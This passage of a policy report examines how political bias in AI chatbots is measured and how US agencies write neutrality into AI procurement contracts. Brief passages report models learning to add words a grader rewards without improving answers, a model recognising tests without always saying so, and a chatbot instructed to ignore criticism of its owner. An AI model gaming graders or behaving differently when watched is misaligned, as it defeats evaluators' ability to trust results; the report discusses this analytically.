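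These scores are hard for outsiders to interpret. They measure the amount of bias but not its direction, so a buyer cannot tell from a score of 0.1 which side the model favours. OpenAI's announcement included only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, while Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives details of its test set and grading criteria. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most of those answers are not about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

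Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology measured the direction of slant by comparing models with real parties. Before the 2026 Swedish election, they gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues, which produced just over 148,000 texts. They classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue, then compared it with the parties' positions. According to Chalmers's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the models were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral and balanced texts, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. Because the political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, the same texts could count as centrist on this test and left-leaning on an American one.

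Counting words requires no grader. Rozado identified 1,000 two-word terms especially common in the speech of each party's members of Congress and measured how often models use them. This works for terms like "death tax", which Republicans use for what Democrats call the estate tax. But a model that explains both parties' arguments fairly will use both parties' terms, and a model can also argue for one side using neutral vocabulary.

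### Ratings by users

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers' slant in pairs, without telling them which model had written which answer. This produced 180,126 evaluations. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

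The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence, since people have little reason to complain about a slant in their own favour. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people in both parties saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models seemed the most left-leaning, with a perceived slant four times that of Google's, and xAI's came second. Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In one answer that people rated as left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

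Like approval scores, user ratings can favor an inaccurate answer. Hall told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions of slant, and suggested that even a plain statement of facts might strike people as biased. In 2025, Hall said that surveys of this size cost too much to run regularly and that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace them. Developers release new models every few months, so the ratings soon apply to products that few people still use.

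### The Washington Post's test and a replication

In June 2026 The Washington Post put the same 30 questions to newer models but replaced the 10,000 raters with one reporter. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a 9th-grade reading level (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. As a check, the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

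The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-only answers half the time. With 30 questions per model, one answer changes a model's share by more than three percentage points, far too little to explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

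OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an independent replication, supports that objection. It reproduces the Post's results for two models and then removes the test's restrictions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
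|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | About the same | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit clearly affected the answers, because it is hard to give two sides of an argument in 30 words. The Post's instruction not to "give the essay a title" may also have mattered. The author suspects that the word "essay" prompted the models to argue for one side, but this is only a guess because the differences in that experiment were within the margin of error.

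The last step is more debatable. The author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed some poor questions, such as one asking whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most Republicans would reject it. But whoever sets the threshold also decides which disputes count. The author openly argues that the Post's article helps Trump pressure AI companies, so the choice deserves some scrutiny, although the code and data are public.

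The slant remained in the replication. Mentioning both sides is a low standard, since a model can describe two policies and recommend the left-wing one every time. When newer models regraded the answers for any sign of preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left to some extent, though only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. The share that leaned left was 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures cover only the questions that remained after the last step.

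The Post's 80% is thus a reasonable estimate for GPT-5.5's very short answers but a poor one for answers of ordinary length. The better length to test depends on the buyer. An agency whose staff ask for two-sentence summaries might care more about the short answers.

The next table compares four developers across three of the methods. The versions differ from one column to the next.

| Developer | Paired prompts, 2025: even-handed pairs | User ratings, 2025 | The Post's test, 2026: left-only answers |
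|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | Indistinguishable from neutral | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | Second most left-leaning | 40% |
| OpenAI | 89% | Most left-leaning | 80% |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | Indistinguishable from neutral | 70% |

Google's models do well and OpenAI's comparatively badly whichever method the tester uses, which suggests that the tests measure a real difference. xAI's results depend heavily on the method. Grok 4 could write equally good essays for either side, but people who read xAI's models' answers to ordinary questions saw a clear lean to the left.

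### How the tester's choices decide who passes

A contract needs a pass mark, and small choices decide whether a model near that mark passes. Suppose an agency asks a panel to rate a model from −2 (left) to +2 (right) and accepts any model whose average is within 0.45 of zero. Republicans give it −0.8 and Democrats −0.2. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found, in which both parties see a left lean and Republicans see a larger one.

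If each party counts equally, the model scores −0.5 and fails. If each person counts equally and 70% of the panel are Democrats, it scores −0.38 and passes. If 70% are Republicans, it scores −0.62. The score changes even though the model and everyone's opinion of it stay the same. Weighting the parties equally seems fairest for a rule about favouring parties, but it gives independents no weight, and an agency could defend a panel that matched the population instead.

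The mix of topics also affects the score. Suppose the same model averages −0.7 on cultural topics such as abortion and −0.2 on economic topics such as trade. It would score −0.5 on a test with six cultural topics and four economic ones, and −0.4 on a test with four cultural and six economic. Anthropic weights every pair in its test equally and acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. That would add another choice, because the parties disagree about which issues are important.

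The choice of grading model can affect the result as much as the choice of panel. In a hypothetical paired-prompt test with 100 pairs and a pass mark of 90%, any grader would accept 84 pairs and reject four. In the other 12, one side gets a full argument and the other gets a polite remark that the issue is complex. The tested model fails with 84% if a strict grader rejects those 12, and passes with 96% if a lenient one accepts them.

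| Tester's choice | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party counts equally | (−0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 2 | −0.50 | Fail |
| Panel is 70% Democratic | 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.8) | −0.38 | Pass |
| Six cultural topics, four economic | (6 × −0.7 + 4 × −0.2) ÷ 10 | −0.50 | Fail |
| Four cultural topics, six economic | (4 × −0.7 + 6 × −0.2) ÷ 10 | −0.40 | Pass |
| Strict grading model | 84 of 100 pairs | 84% | Fail |
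| Lenient grading model | 84 + 12 of 100 pairs | 96% | Pass |

Graders have disagreed in practice. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, grading a sample of 250 prompts, sometimes accepted pairs of answers that Claude rejected. In these pairs, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked, or one side got a clearly better argument. The gap between the two graders was widest for Llama 4, the model with the lowest score, so the choice of grader would have mattered most to the supplier most at risk of failing.

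Graders may have a political slant of their own. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) had each of eight LLMs write articles with an assigned political leaning and later judge them without being told where they came from. The models favoured Democratic positions over Republican ones. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly labelled "Far Left" articles 19.2% of the time and "Far Right" ones only 2.0% of the time. A grader with this bias could mark down a balanced supplier for leaning left and miss a supplier that leaned far to the right.

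An agency could also set the pass mark to favour a particular supplier. With a pass mark of 95.5%, Gemini and Grok would have passed Anthropic's 2025 evaluation and both Claude models would have failed, though Anthropic calls the differences between their scores very small. Anthropic also warns that scores can vary from run to run by more than the published margins of error.

### Training towards the tests

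Developers use tests like these to change their models as well as measure them. OpenAI writes that it built its evaluation to "test and train" models on realistic use. If a test's grader replaces human raters in post-training, the model gradually learns to write what the grader rewards.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models for answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that someone could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to respect traditional values alongside more progressive ones. The company reinforces this training with instructions in Claude's system prompt, which it updates regularly. Customers who build their own products on Claude need not follow those standards and can give the model political views of their choosing.

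Some of these aims conflict. An early trait discouraged Claude from producing rhetoric for political ads or propaganda, but under the paired-prompt test, declining to write a persuasive political essay counts as a refusal. Most of Fable 5's refusals were of that kind. Improving one score can worsen another, so someone has to decide which matters more.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a simple instruction to take a neutral stance made a model's answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans, and users trusted the results more. The neutral answers used more words like "balance" and "complex", and ratings alone cannot show whether they were fairer or only sounded fairer. Automated graders have the same problem. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives relies partly on words such as "however" and "although", which a model can learn to add without improving its argument.

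Training on a test is legitimate if it improves the behavior the test is meant to measure. Mythos 5.1 scored higher because it treated the two sides more equally when users asked it to tell funny political stories or convince them of something, a change users would presumably notice. Training on a test is riskier when the developer knows the exact questions. Anthropic has published its prompts and grader instructions so others can check the results, but any supplier can also train on them and then submit the score to a government buyer.

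### What a good score leaves out

A high score applies only to the product as tested. Most tests send one question to a model that has no information about the user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, each participant asked ChatGPT the same questions twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or around a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, mainly because of what they emphasised. The shift was small and the results are preliminary, but the usual tests would not detect even a much larger shift. An average over all users could also hide it, because the shifts for Democrats and Republicans went in opposite directions and would largely cancel out.

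OpenAI's test also excludes web search, which could lead a model with no slant of its own to pass on the slant of its sources. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots in 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one identified a site as partisan. In the Convovo study, Grok's search results included the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23% of its answers.

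Anthropic's test looks at one reply to one short prompt, so it also cannot detect a model that starts out balanced and gradually adopts the user's politics over a long conversation. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's June system card reports significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, which does not always mention it in its written reasoning. That finding concerns tests in general, and there is no direct evidence that this awareness affects the political ones.

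A model could get a very high even-handedness score with false answers, such as equally convincing invented statistics for both sides, because the grader compares the two answers in a pair with each other. A buyer whose contract requires truthfulness as well as neutrality would need a separate test of accuracy.

An agency can avoid some of these problems by testing the product its staff will use, including its search and system prompt, with questions the supplier has not seen. Secret questions are harder to train for. But if the agency also keeps the topics, the panel and the grader secret, as its contract may allow, a supplier that fails cannot tell whether its model or the agency's choices were responsible.

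## How the US government writes neutrality into AI contracts

A supplier's contract determines what neutrality means, what happens if the model falls short, and whether the supplier can see the test it failed. Several agencies have written their own clauses to carry out Trump's order and Vought's memo. The wording has changed at each stage, sometimes enough to determine whether a particular model complies.

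### Executive Order 14319

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets two standards for LLMs, called the Unbiased AI Principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

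The preamble to Trump's order defines DEI broadly. The definition covers distorting facts about race or sex, which the truth-seeking principle would forbid anyway, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and transgenderism. Economists, for example, have tested for hiring discrimination by sending employers matched applications under different names. A model that explained their findings would be answering truthfully, but an official who took the preamble literally could still call the answer DEI. Because the definition is in the preamble and not in the principles, it guides officials without strictly binding them.

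The words "manipulate" and "intentionally" make the neutrality principle mostly a rule about intent, so a slant that a model picked up from its training text may not violate it. An agency could argue that a developer who measures a slant and releases the model anyway has acted intentionally, but the order leaves this unresolved.

The exception for users allows one-sided output that a user asks for, such as a speech in favour of a carbon tax requested by an official. It also lets a developer keep a judgment that is "readily accessible to the end user", and Trump instructed OMB to let suppliers show this by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. On that reading, the order is partly a disclosure rule. Since xAI now publishes Grok's system prompts, it could argue that even an instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased is accessible to every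 user. A civil servant using an agency's chatbot would probably never look for that instruction, and the order does not define how easy access must be.

Trump also directed agencies to put the principles into each new LLM contract. If an agency terminates a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the supplier must pay the cost of taking the system out of service. Other instructions are milder than the order's title suggests, requiring OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and let suppliers comply in different ways.

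### The OMB memo

Vought's memo, numbered M-26-04, repeats both principles almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". It then turns them mainly into a demand for documents. An agency buying an LLM must ask for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and evaluated the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

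None of these has to include a measurement of political slant. A large developer could meet the minimum with documents already on its website and an email address.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for what Vought calls enhanced transparency. This covers the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the results and methods of any bias evaluations, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations. One example Vought gives of a bias evaluation is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics, but he doesn't require one or set a pass mark. He also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

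The agency chooses the level of documentation according to how it plans to use the model. Vought suggests that a chatbot for the public may need more documentation. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, he expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality. The distinction is sensible, but it means two agencies buying the same model can ask for very different evidence.

The memo exempts national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding military forces. Vought still encourages agencies to apply the principles to these systems where feasible. The memo also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Vought recommends checks instead of contract terms for models that an agency gets under a free open-source licence. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which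 had to include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo's two-year term ends in December 2027.

### Materiality and the False Claims Act

Vought tells agencies to identify the disclosures they require as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". He says this is meant to support ending the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a problem. But materiality is also an element of a claim under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, which neither the order nor the memo mentions.

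A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 per claim as of 2025. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. An invoice can count as false even if it lists the right product at the right price. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a supplier can be liable if its bill describes what it provided but conceals that the supplier broke a requirement material to payment.

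Suppose a supplier charges an agency $100,000 a month for a chatbot. The contract requires the supplier to share the results of both tests it has run for political slant, but it shares only the good one. If a court found all 12 invoices from the first year false and valued the chatbot at nothing, the supplier would owe $3.6 million in damages and between about $170,000 and $340,000 in penalties. A court would probably value a working chatbot at much more than nothing, which would reduce the damages. An employee who knew about the hidden test could sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. The Justice Department could join the suit, leave the employee to pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it.

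The Supreme Court held in *Escobar* that labeling a contract term material is relevant but not decisive, and that if the government keeps paying after it learns of a breach, this is strong evidence that the breach was not material. Neutrality is also a poor basis for a fraud case, because a supplier can honestly believe that its model is neutral under one of several reasonable definitions. A supplier faces a greater risk of fraud liability if it hides or misstates something specific, such as a test result or a line in the system prompt. It can reduce that risk by disclosing its bad results along with the good ones.

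Trump had already used materiality this way in his campaign against DEI programmes. In January 2025, he ordered agencies to make federal contractors agree that their compliance with anti-discrimination law was material under the False Claims Act. Suppliers therefore had reason to notice the word in Vought's memo. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) advised them to review the new clauses carefully to reduce the risk of termination or "legal exposure".

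### The Energy Department's clause

In May 2026, the Energy Department told its contracting officers, who sign and manage its contracts, how to carry out Vought's memo. The department's *Implementation of OMB Memo M-26-04* (2026) includes a complete clause that goes further than the memo in three ways.

The clause has its own definition of neutrality. By default, the supplier's system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", whether or not anyone intended the bias. A model that picked up a slant from its training text could therefore comply with Trump's order and still violate the clause. Taken literally, the clause also forbids disfavouring the view that the 2020 election was stolen. It requires accuracy too, but doesn't specify which requirement takes priority.

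The Energy Department also treats more of the contract as "material". Vought applied that term to the disclosures, while the department's clause makes compliance with the principles themselves a condition of payment. This would help a plaintiff argue that every invoice for a slanted model is false, although the plaintiff would still have to show that the supplier knew.

Finally, the supplier must periodically test the system for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", using paired prompts where feasible, and verify at least once a year, unless the department specifies otherwise, that the system still complies. If the supplier finds a demographic bias in the hiring tool that scores women lower than men, adjusting the tool could be what this clause requires. But an official who relied on the order's preamble might call the adjustment a manipulation of representation by sex.

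Before acting against a supplier under the clause, the department must reasonably determine that there has been a material failure, send written notice and allow time to correct it. If the supplier doesn't fix the problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or terminate the contract. Federal agencies consult that history when they choose between bidders, so a recorded failure can hurt the supplier's chances of winning other contracts.

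The department's instructions apply only when AI is a predominant function of what it is buying, and they exclude its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories. The instructions have no end date, so they would stay in force after Vought's memo lapsed unless the department cancelled them.

### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, could affect more suppliers than any other because of GSA's central role in purchasing. GSA published a draft in March 2026, a revised draft in June and a final version in the autumn.

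The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was in some ways stricter than the order. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma and banned intentionally encoded partisan judgments without the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. A developer could no longer comply by publishing its system prompt. GSA could test the model at any time with its own benchmarks and did not have to disclose its methods, data, or results. But suppliers only had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles.

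Two less noticed terms would have given officials a good deal of power. The system could not have refused a request because of the developer's discretionary policies, and the government could have used it for "any lawful Government purpose", so a developer that bans political persuasion could not have enforced the ban against a federal agency. If the government asked, suppliers would also have had to carry out, "to the maximum extent possible", any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract, which means a later OMB director could have changed a supplier's obligations with a memo.

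GSA dropped the ban on refusals and the broad licence in June. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), only the neutrality terms became stricter. GSA removed the reference to DEI, but it also removed the words "commercial efforts", so suppliers had to "ensure" compliance. It listed ways of introducing ideological content, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. GSA could still keep its tests secret, but it would have to reveal them if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against a supplier.

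The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will reports that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Suppliers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual questions and give priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
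| When it applies | A supplier provides AI or uses it to perform the contract | An LLM processes government data, with some exceptions | The government buys an LLM or a product in which one is a material feature |
| Supplier's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Ensure" that the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate and objective |
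| DEI named | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on embedding partisan judgments | Yes | Yes, with a list of methods | No |
| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

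GSA changed the truth-seeking requirement to a duty to make reasonable efforts and removed the duty to be neutral. But it can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and the government can suspend a model that fails, even though its supplier has no duty to keep it neutral.

The power to suspend is only partly new, because standard federal contracts already let the government end an agreement for its own convenience. The government must then pay for the work done and some of the costs of stopping. Termination for cause requires a breach, which the supplier can contest. Suspending a chatbot leaves the contract in place and requires no finding of wrongdoing, but a supplier that charges by use may stop earning money from it.

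The clause also requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that materially increases a model's bias or makes its answers less truthful. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that suppliers have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of contracts from which agencies order. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

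### What suppliers objected to and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of government contractors, objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that terms like "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" are subjective and impossible to test for, so contracting officers would enforce them inconsistently. It wanted objective criteria or an established evaluation method instead. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says that it and three other advocacy organisations asked GSA to remove the principles completely.

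GSA mostly did so, although suppliers must still provide documents and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles" on request. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, who welcomed the changes. She said they "reflect how unworkable this requirement is", but that GSA could only do so much while Trump's order remained in force. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean any content that officials had decided was ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the shorter clause offered less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an administration could still broadly interpret the duty to be accurate and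 objective.

Anex-Ries is probably right that the final clause is safer for suppliers than either draft. An official who wants to punish a company for its model's politics can no longer accuse it of breaking a vague neutrality standard and then bill it for an unlimited amount. But the official could still order a test and suspend the model, which would often be enough to pressure the company.

Trade groups also objected to secret tests. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, pointed out that a supplier would learn how the government had tested its model only once the government was already trying to terminate the contract. The methods could change with a new administration, or because an official was unhappy with how a company had negotiated. The association accepted that GSA had a reason to keep the exact tests secret.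 It asked only for a general description at signing that the government could not change later, which is a good compromise. BSA, a software industry group, similarly asked GSA to use widely available evaluations instead of its own undisclosed ones. The final clause still lets the government choose the factors it tests for.

The association also argued that the ban on introducing ideological judgments through "training data selection" would put virtually every LLM in violation, because all developers select their data intentionally. This overstates the problem, since the draft banned selecting data in order to embed partisan judgments, which most selection does not do. Its point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is stronger. A small company that builds a specialised product on such a model cannot find out why the original developer included or excluded particular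 texts, so it could not honestly certify that nobody had introduced an ideological judgment. GSA removed the ban.

Companies that resell models or build products on them raised the same difficulty about the whole clause. The coalition noted that a model's neutrality depends mainly on its training, which these companies cannot change, and that large developers offer standard terms and don't sign compliance statements for individual customers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which sells data software to government, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything that another company's model does. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA responded by requiring suppliers to pass obligations on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main supplier is still responsible for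 carrying out the clause and must now make "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors. A reseller may still lose business over a slant in another company's model.

Suppliers also wanted to know how long they would have to fix a problem and how much they might owe. The June draft required written notice and a chance to correct, which Crowell & Moring listed among the protections for contractors. The coalition replied that the draft set no time limit for corrections, and it suggested 30 or 60 days. It also complained that companies could not price their bids while the cap on decommissioning costs was blank. GSA's 25% cap solves that problem by limiting what a supplier would owe on a $2 million order to $500,000.

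A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and was using the feedback to clarify obligations and reduce duplicated work. GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of its changes, so it is hard to know which objections persuaded it or why it widened the power to suspend.

### The Pentagon's templates

The day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued guidance that kept the principles GSA had mostly removed. John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, wrote in a 20 October memo that compliance with the order and Vought's memo was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the guidance. The office that needs the AI uses one to choose which disclosures to require. Another lists the documents bidders must provide, and the last contains language for the contract.

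Tenaglia made the templates adaptable, so the Army, the Navy and other parts of the department can fit the wording to the context and risk of each purchase. This makes sense for a department that buys both office chatbots and specialised planning software, but suppliers may therefore face several versions of the principles within it. Because the White House exempted national security systems, the requirement applies most clearly to ordinary administrative tools.

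A developer that sells the same model to all three agencies must meet three standards. The Energy Department forbids a systematic slant even if nobody intended it, GSA requires reasonable efforts at accuracy and can test for ideological content, and the Pentagon uses Trump's principles with its own changes. The developer could write a separate system prompt for each agency, but a single version for all three would have to satisfy the strictest reading of each standard.

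### One chatbot purchase, step by step

Suppose the Energy Department wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about heating and insulation. A software integrator offers one built on a large developer's model, to which the integrator has added its own system prompt and a search tool. The table shows each step of the purchase under the department's instructions and who makes each decision.

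| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracting officer | Whether AI is a predominant function of the purchase |
| Impact assessment | The office that wants the chatbot, with the department's information and AI officials | Whether the chatbot is low, moderate or high impact |
| Request for bids | The same office and the contracting officer | Whether to ask for more than the minimum disclosure |
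| Supplier's evidence | The developer and the integrator | Which evaluations to run beyond those required, and how to explain the results |
| Award | Contracting officer | Which bid to accept |
| Testing before launch | The integrator and the department | Which questions to use and which results are acceptable |
| Complaint | The integrator first, then the department | Whether a reported answer is part of a systematic bias |
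| Notice of non-compliance | The department, normally through the contracting officer | Whether the failure is material and how long the supplier has to correct it |
| Correction | The integrator proposes a plan and the department accepts or rejects it | What would count as fixing the problem |
| Penalty | Contracting officer | Whether to withhold payment, suspend functions, record poor performance or terminate |
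| Appeal | A board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims | Whether the contract allowed what the department did |

The early steps are mostly routine. This chatbot gives general information and does not decide who gets a benefit, so the office would probably not class it as high impact. The department's chief AI officer would then not have to approve the purchase in writing. The office would be wise to ask for enhanced disclosure because the public will use the chatbot.

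The testing requirements are more open to dispute. The department's clause refers to test suites that are both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined", so it is unclear whether the contractor or the government writes the questions. The clause also sets no pass mark, so an official would have to decide whether, for example, a paired-prompt score of 94% is good enough.

After launch, a householder asks the chatbot whether to replace a gas boiler. It compares the costs and adds that burning gas contributes to global warming. A staff member reports the answer as ideological. The answer is accurate, as the contract requires, but the department's clause also rules out promoting a viewpoint by default, and the householder asked only about a boiler. The contracting officer could reasonably dismiss the complaint. An officer whose superiors regard climate change as a partisan cause could instead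 ask for more examples, find a pattern and issue a notice.

The integrator cannot retrain the developer's model, but it can add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot not to mention climate change unless the user does. Most companies would add the line, because it would cost almost nothing and a dispute could put their payments and performance records at risk. The department would then have changed what the public reads without imposing a formal penalty, and no judge would have considered whether the original answer was biased.

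If the integrator refuses and the department terminates the contract, the integrator can appeal, and the government has to prove that the termination was justified. The developer usually cannot appeal, even though the dispute is about its model, because it has no contract with the department. If the department had bought the chatbot under GSA's clause alone, it could have suspended the chatbot on the day of the complaint, without first giving notice or time for a correction.

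## How a neutrality rule can be used to favour one side

In the boiler example, an official removed climate change from a public chatbot without breaking a rule or imposing a penalty. An official of the other party could do the same to an answer that focuses on the price of heat pumps. This is partisan use, which means applying a rule so that it helps one party or viewpoint, whatever the rule's wording. Officials can do it when they interpret the rule, test for compliance or choose which company to punish, and sometimes a letter to the company is enough. There are documented cases of some of these methods, while others are so far only possibilities.

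### Vague terms

A vague rule lets an official use a word that both parties accept, such as "objectivity", to object to an answer that only one party dislikes. The supplier cannot prove that the official has misread the word, because nobody has defined it. Like the integrator in the boiler example, the supplier will probably change the answer rather than argue.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a standard of this kind in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would cover any company that markets AI systems, whether or not the company sells to the government. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. Federal law bans business practices that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something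 that matters to their decisions. AI companies advertise their products as accurate, so a company that secretly trains a model to put some other goal first is deceiving its customers. Ordinary mistakes don't count, and a company can pursue other goals if it discloses them to users prominently and continuously.

Undisclosed objectives in AI models are a real problem. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objects to parts of the proposal but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers had unexpected objectives. A good test case would be a chatbot sold as "truth-seeking" whose instructions told it to ignore criticism of its owner, as Grok's briefly did.

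Deciding what counts as a distortion is difficult. PPC Land points out that the FTC doesn't say where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins. The FTC concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", as quoted by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that want the proposal withdrawn.

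Even a requirement that models be accurate can be used to favour one side, because officials may be wrong about the facts. The three groups cite a White House memorandum of April 2025, which said that a former cybersecurity official had "falsely and baselessly denied that the 2020 election was rigged and stolen". If the FTC relied on the White House for its facts, it could treat the correct answer about the 2020 election as a distortion. The groups add that a future commission could use the same power over answers about climate science, vaccines or American history.

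Neither the FTC nor a purchasing agency is known to have made a developer change an answer like these. The FTC's statement would also create no new legal duty, since the agency would still have to prove deception in court. The FTC closed the comment period on 31 July, and no final version was known by early December.

### One-sided examples

Examples can make a rule partisan even if its wording is even-handed. Officials with little time look for whatever resembles the examples, and developers, expecting this, do the same. If every example shows slant towards one side, slant towards the other gets less attention.

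Neutrality rules have already been drafted in ways that favour one side, though the effect on enforcement is unknown. Trump's order names only DEI as a dogma, and David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The order does not mention Grok's "white genocide" posts, which appeared two months before Trump signed it. The FTC's examples a year later were similarly one-sided. It warned about a developer who trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, and about companies that put "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy.

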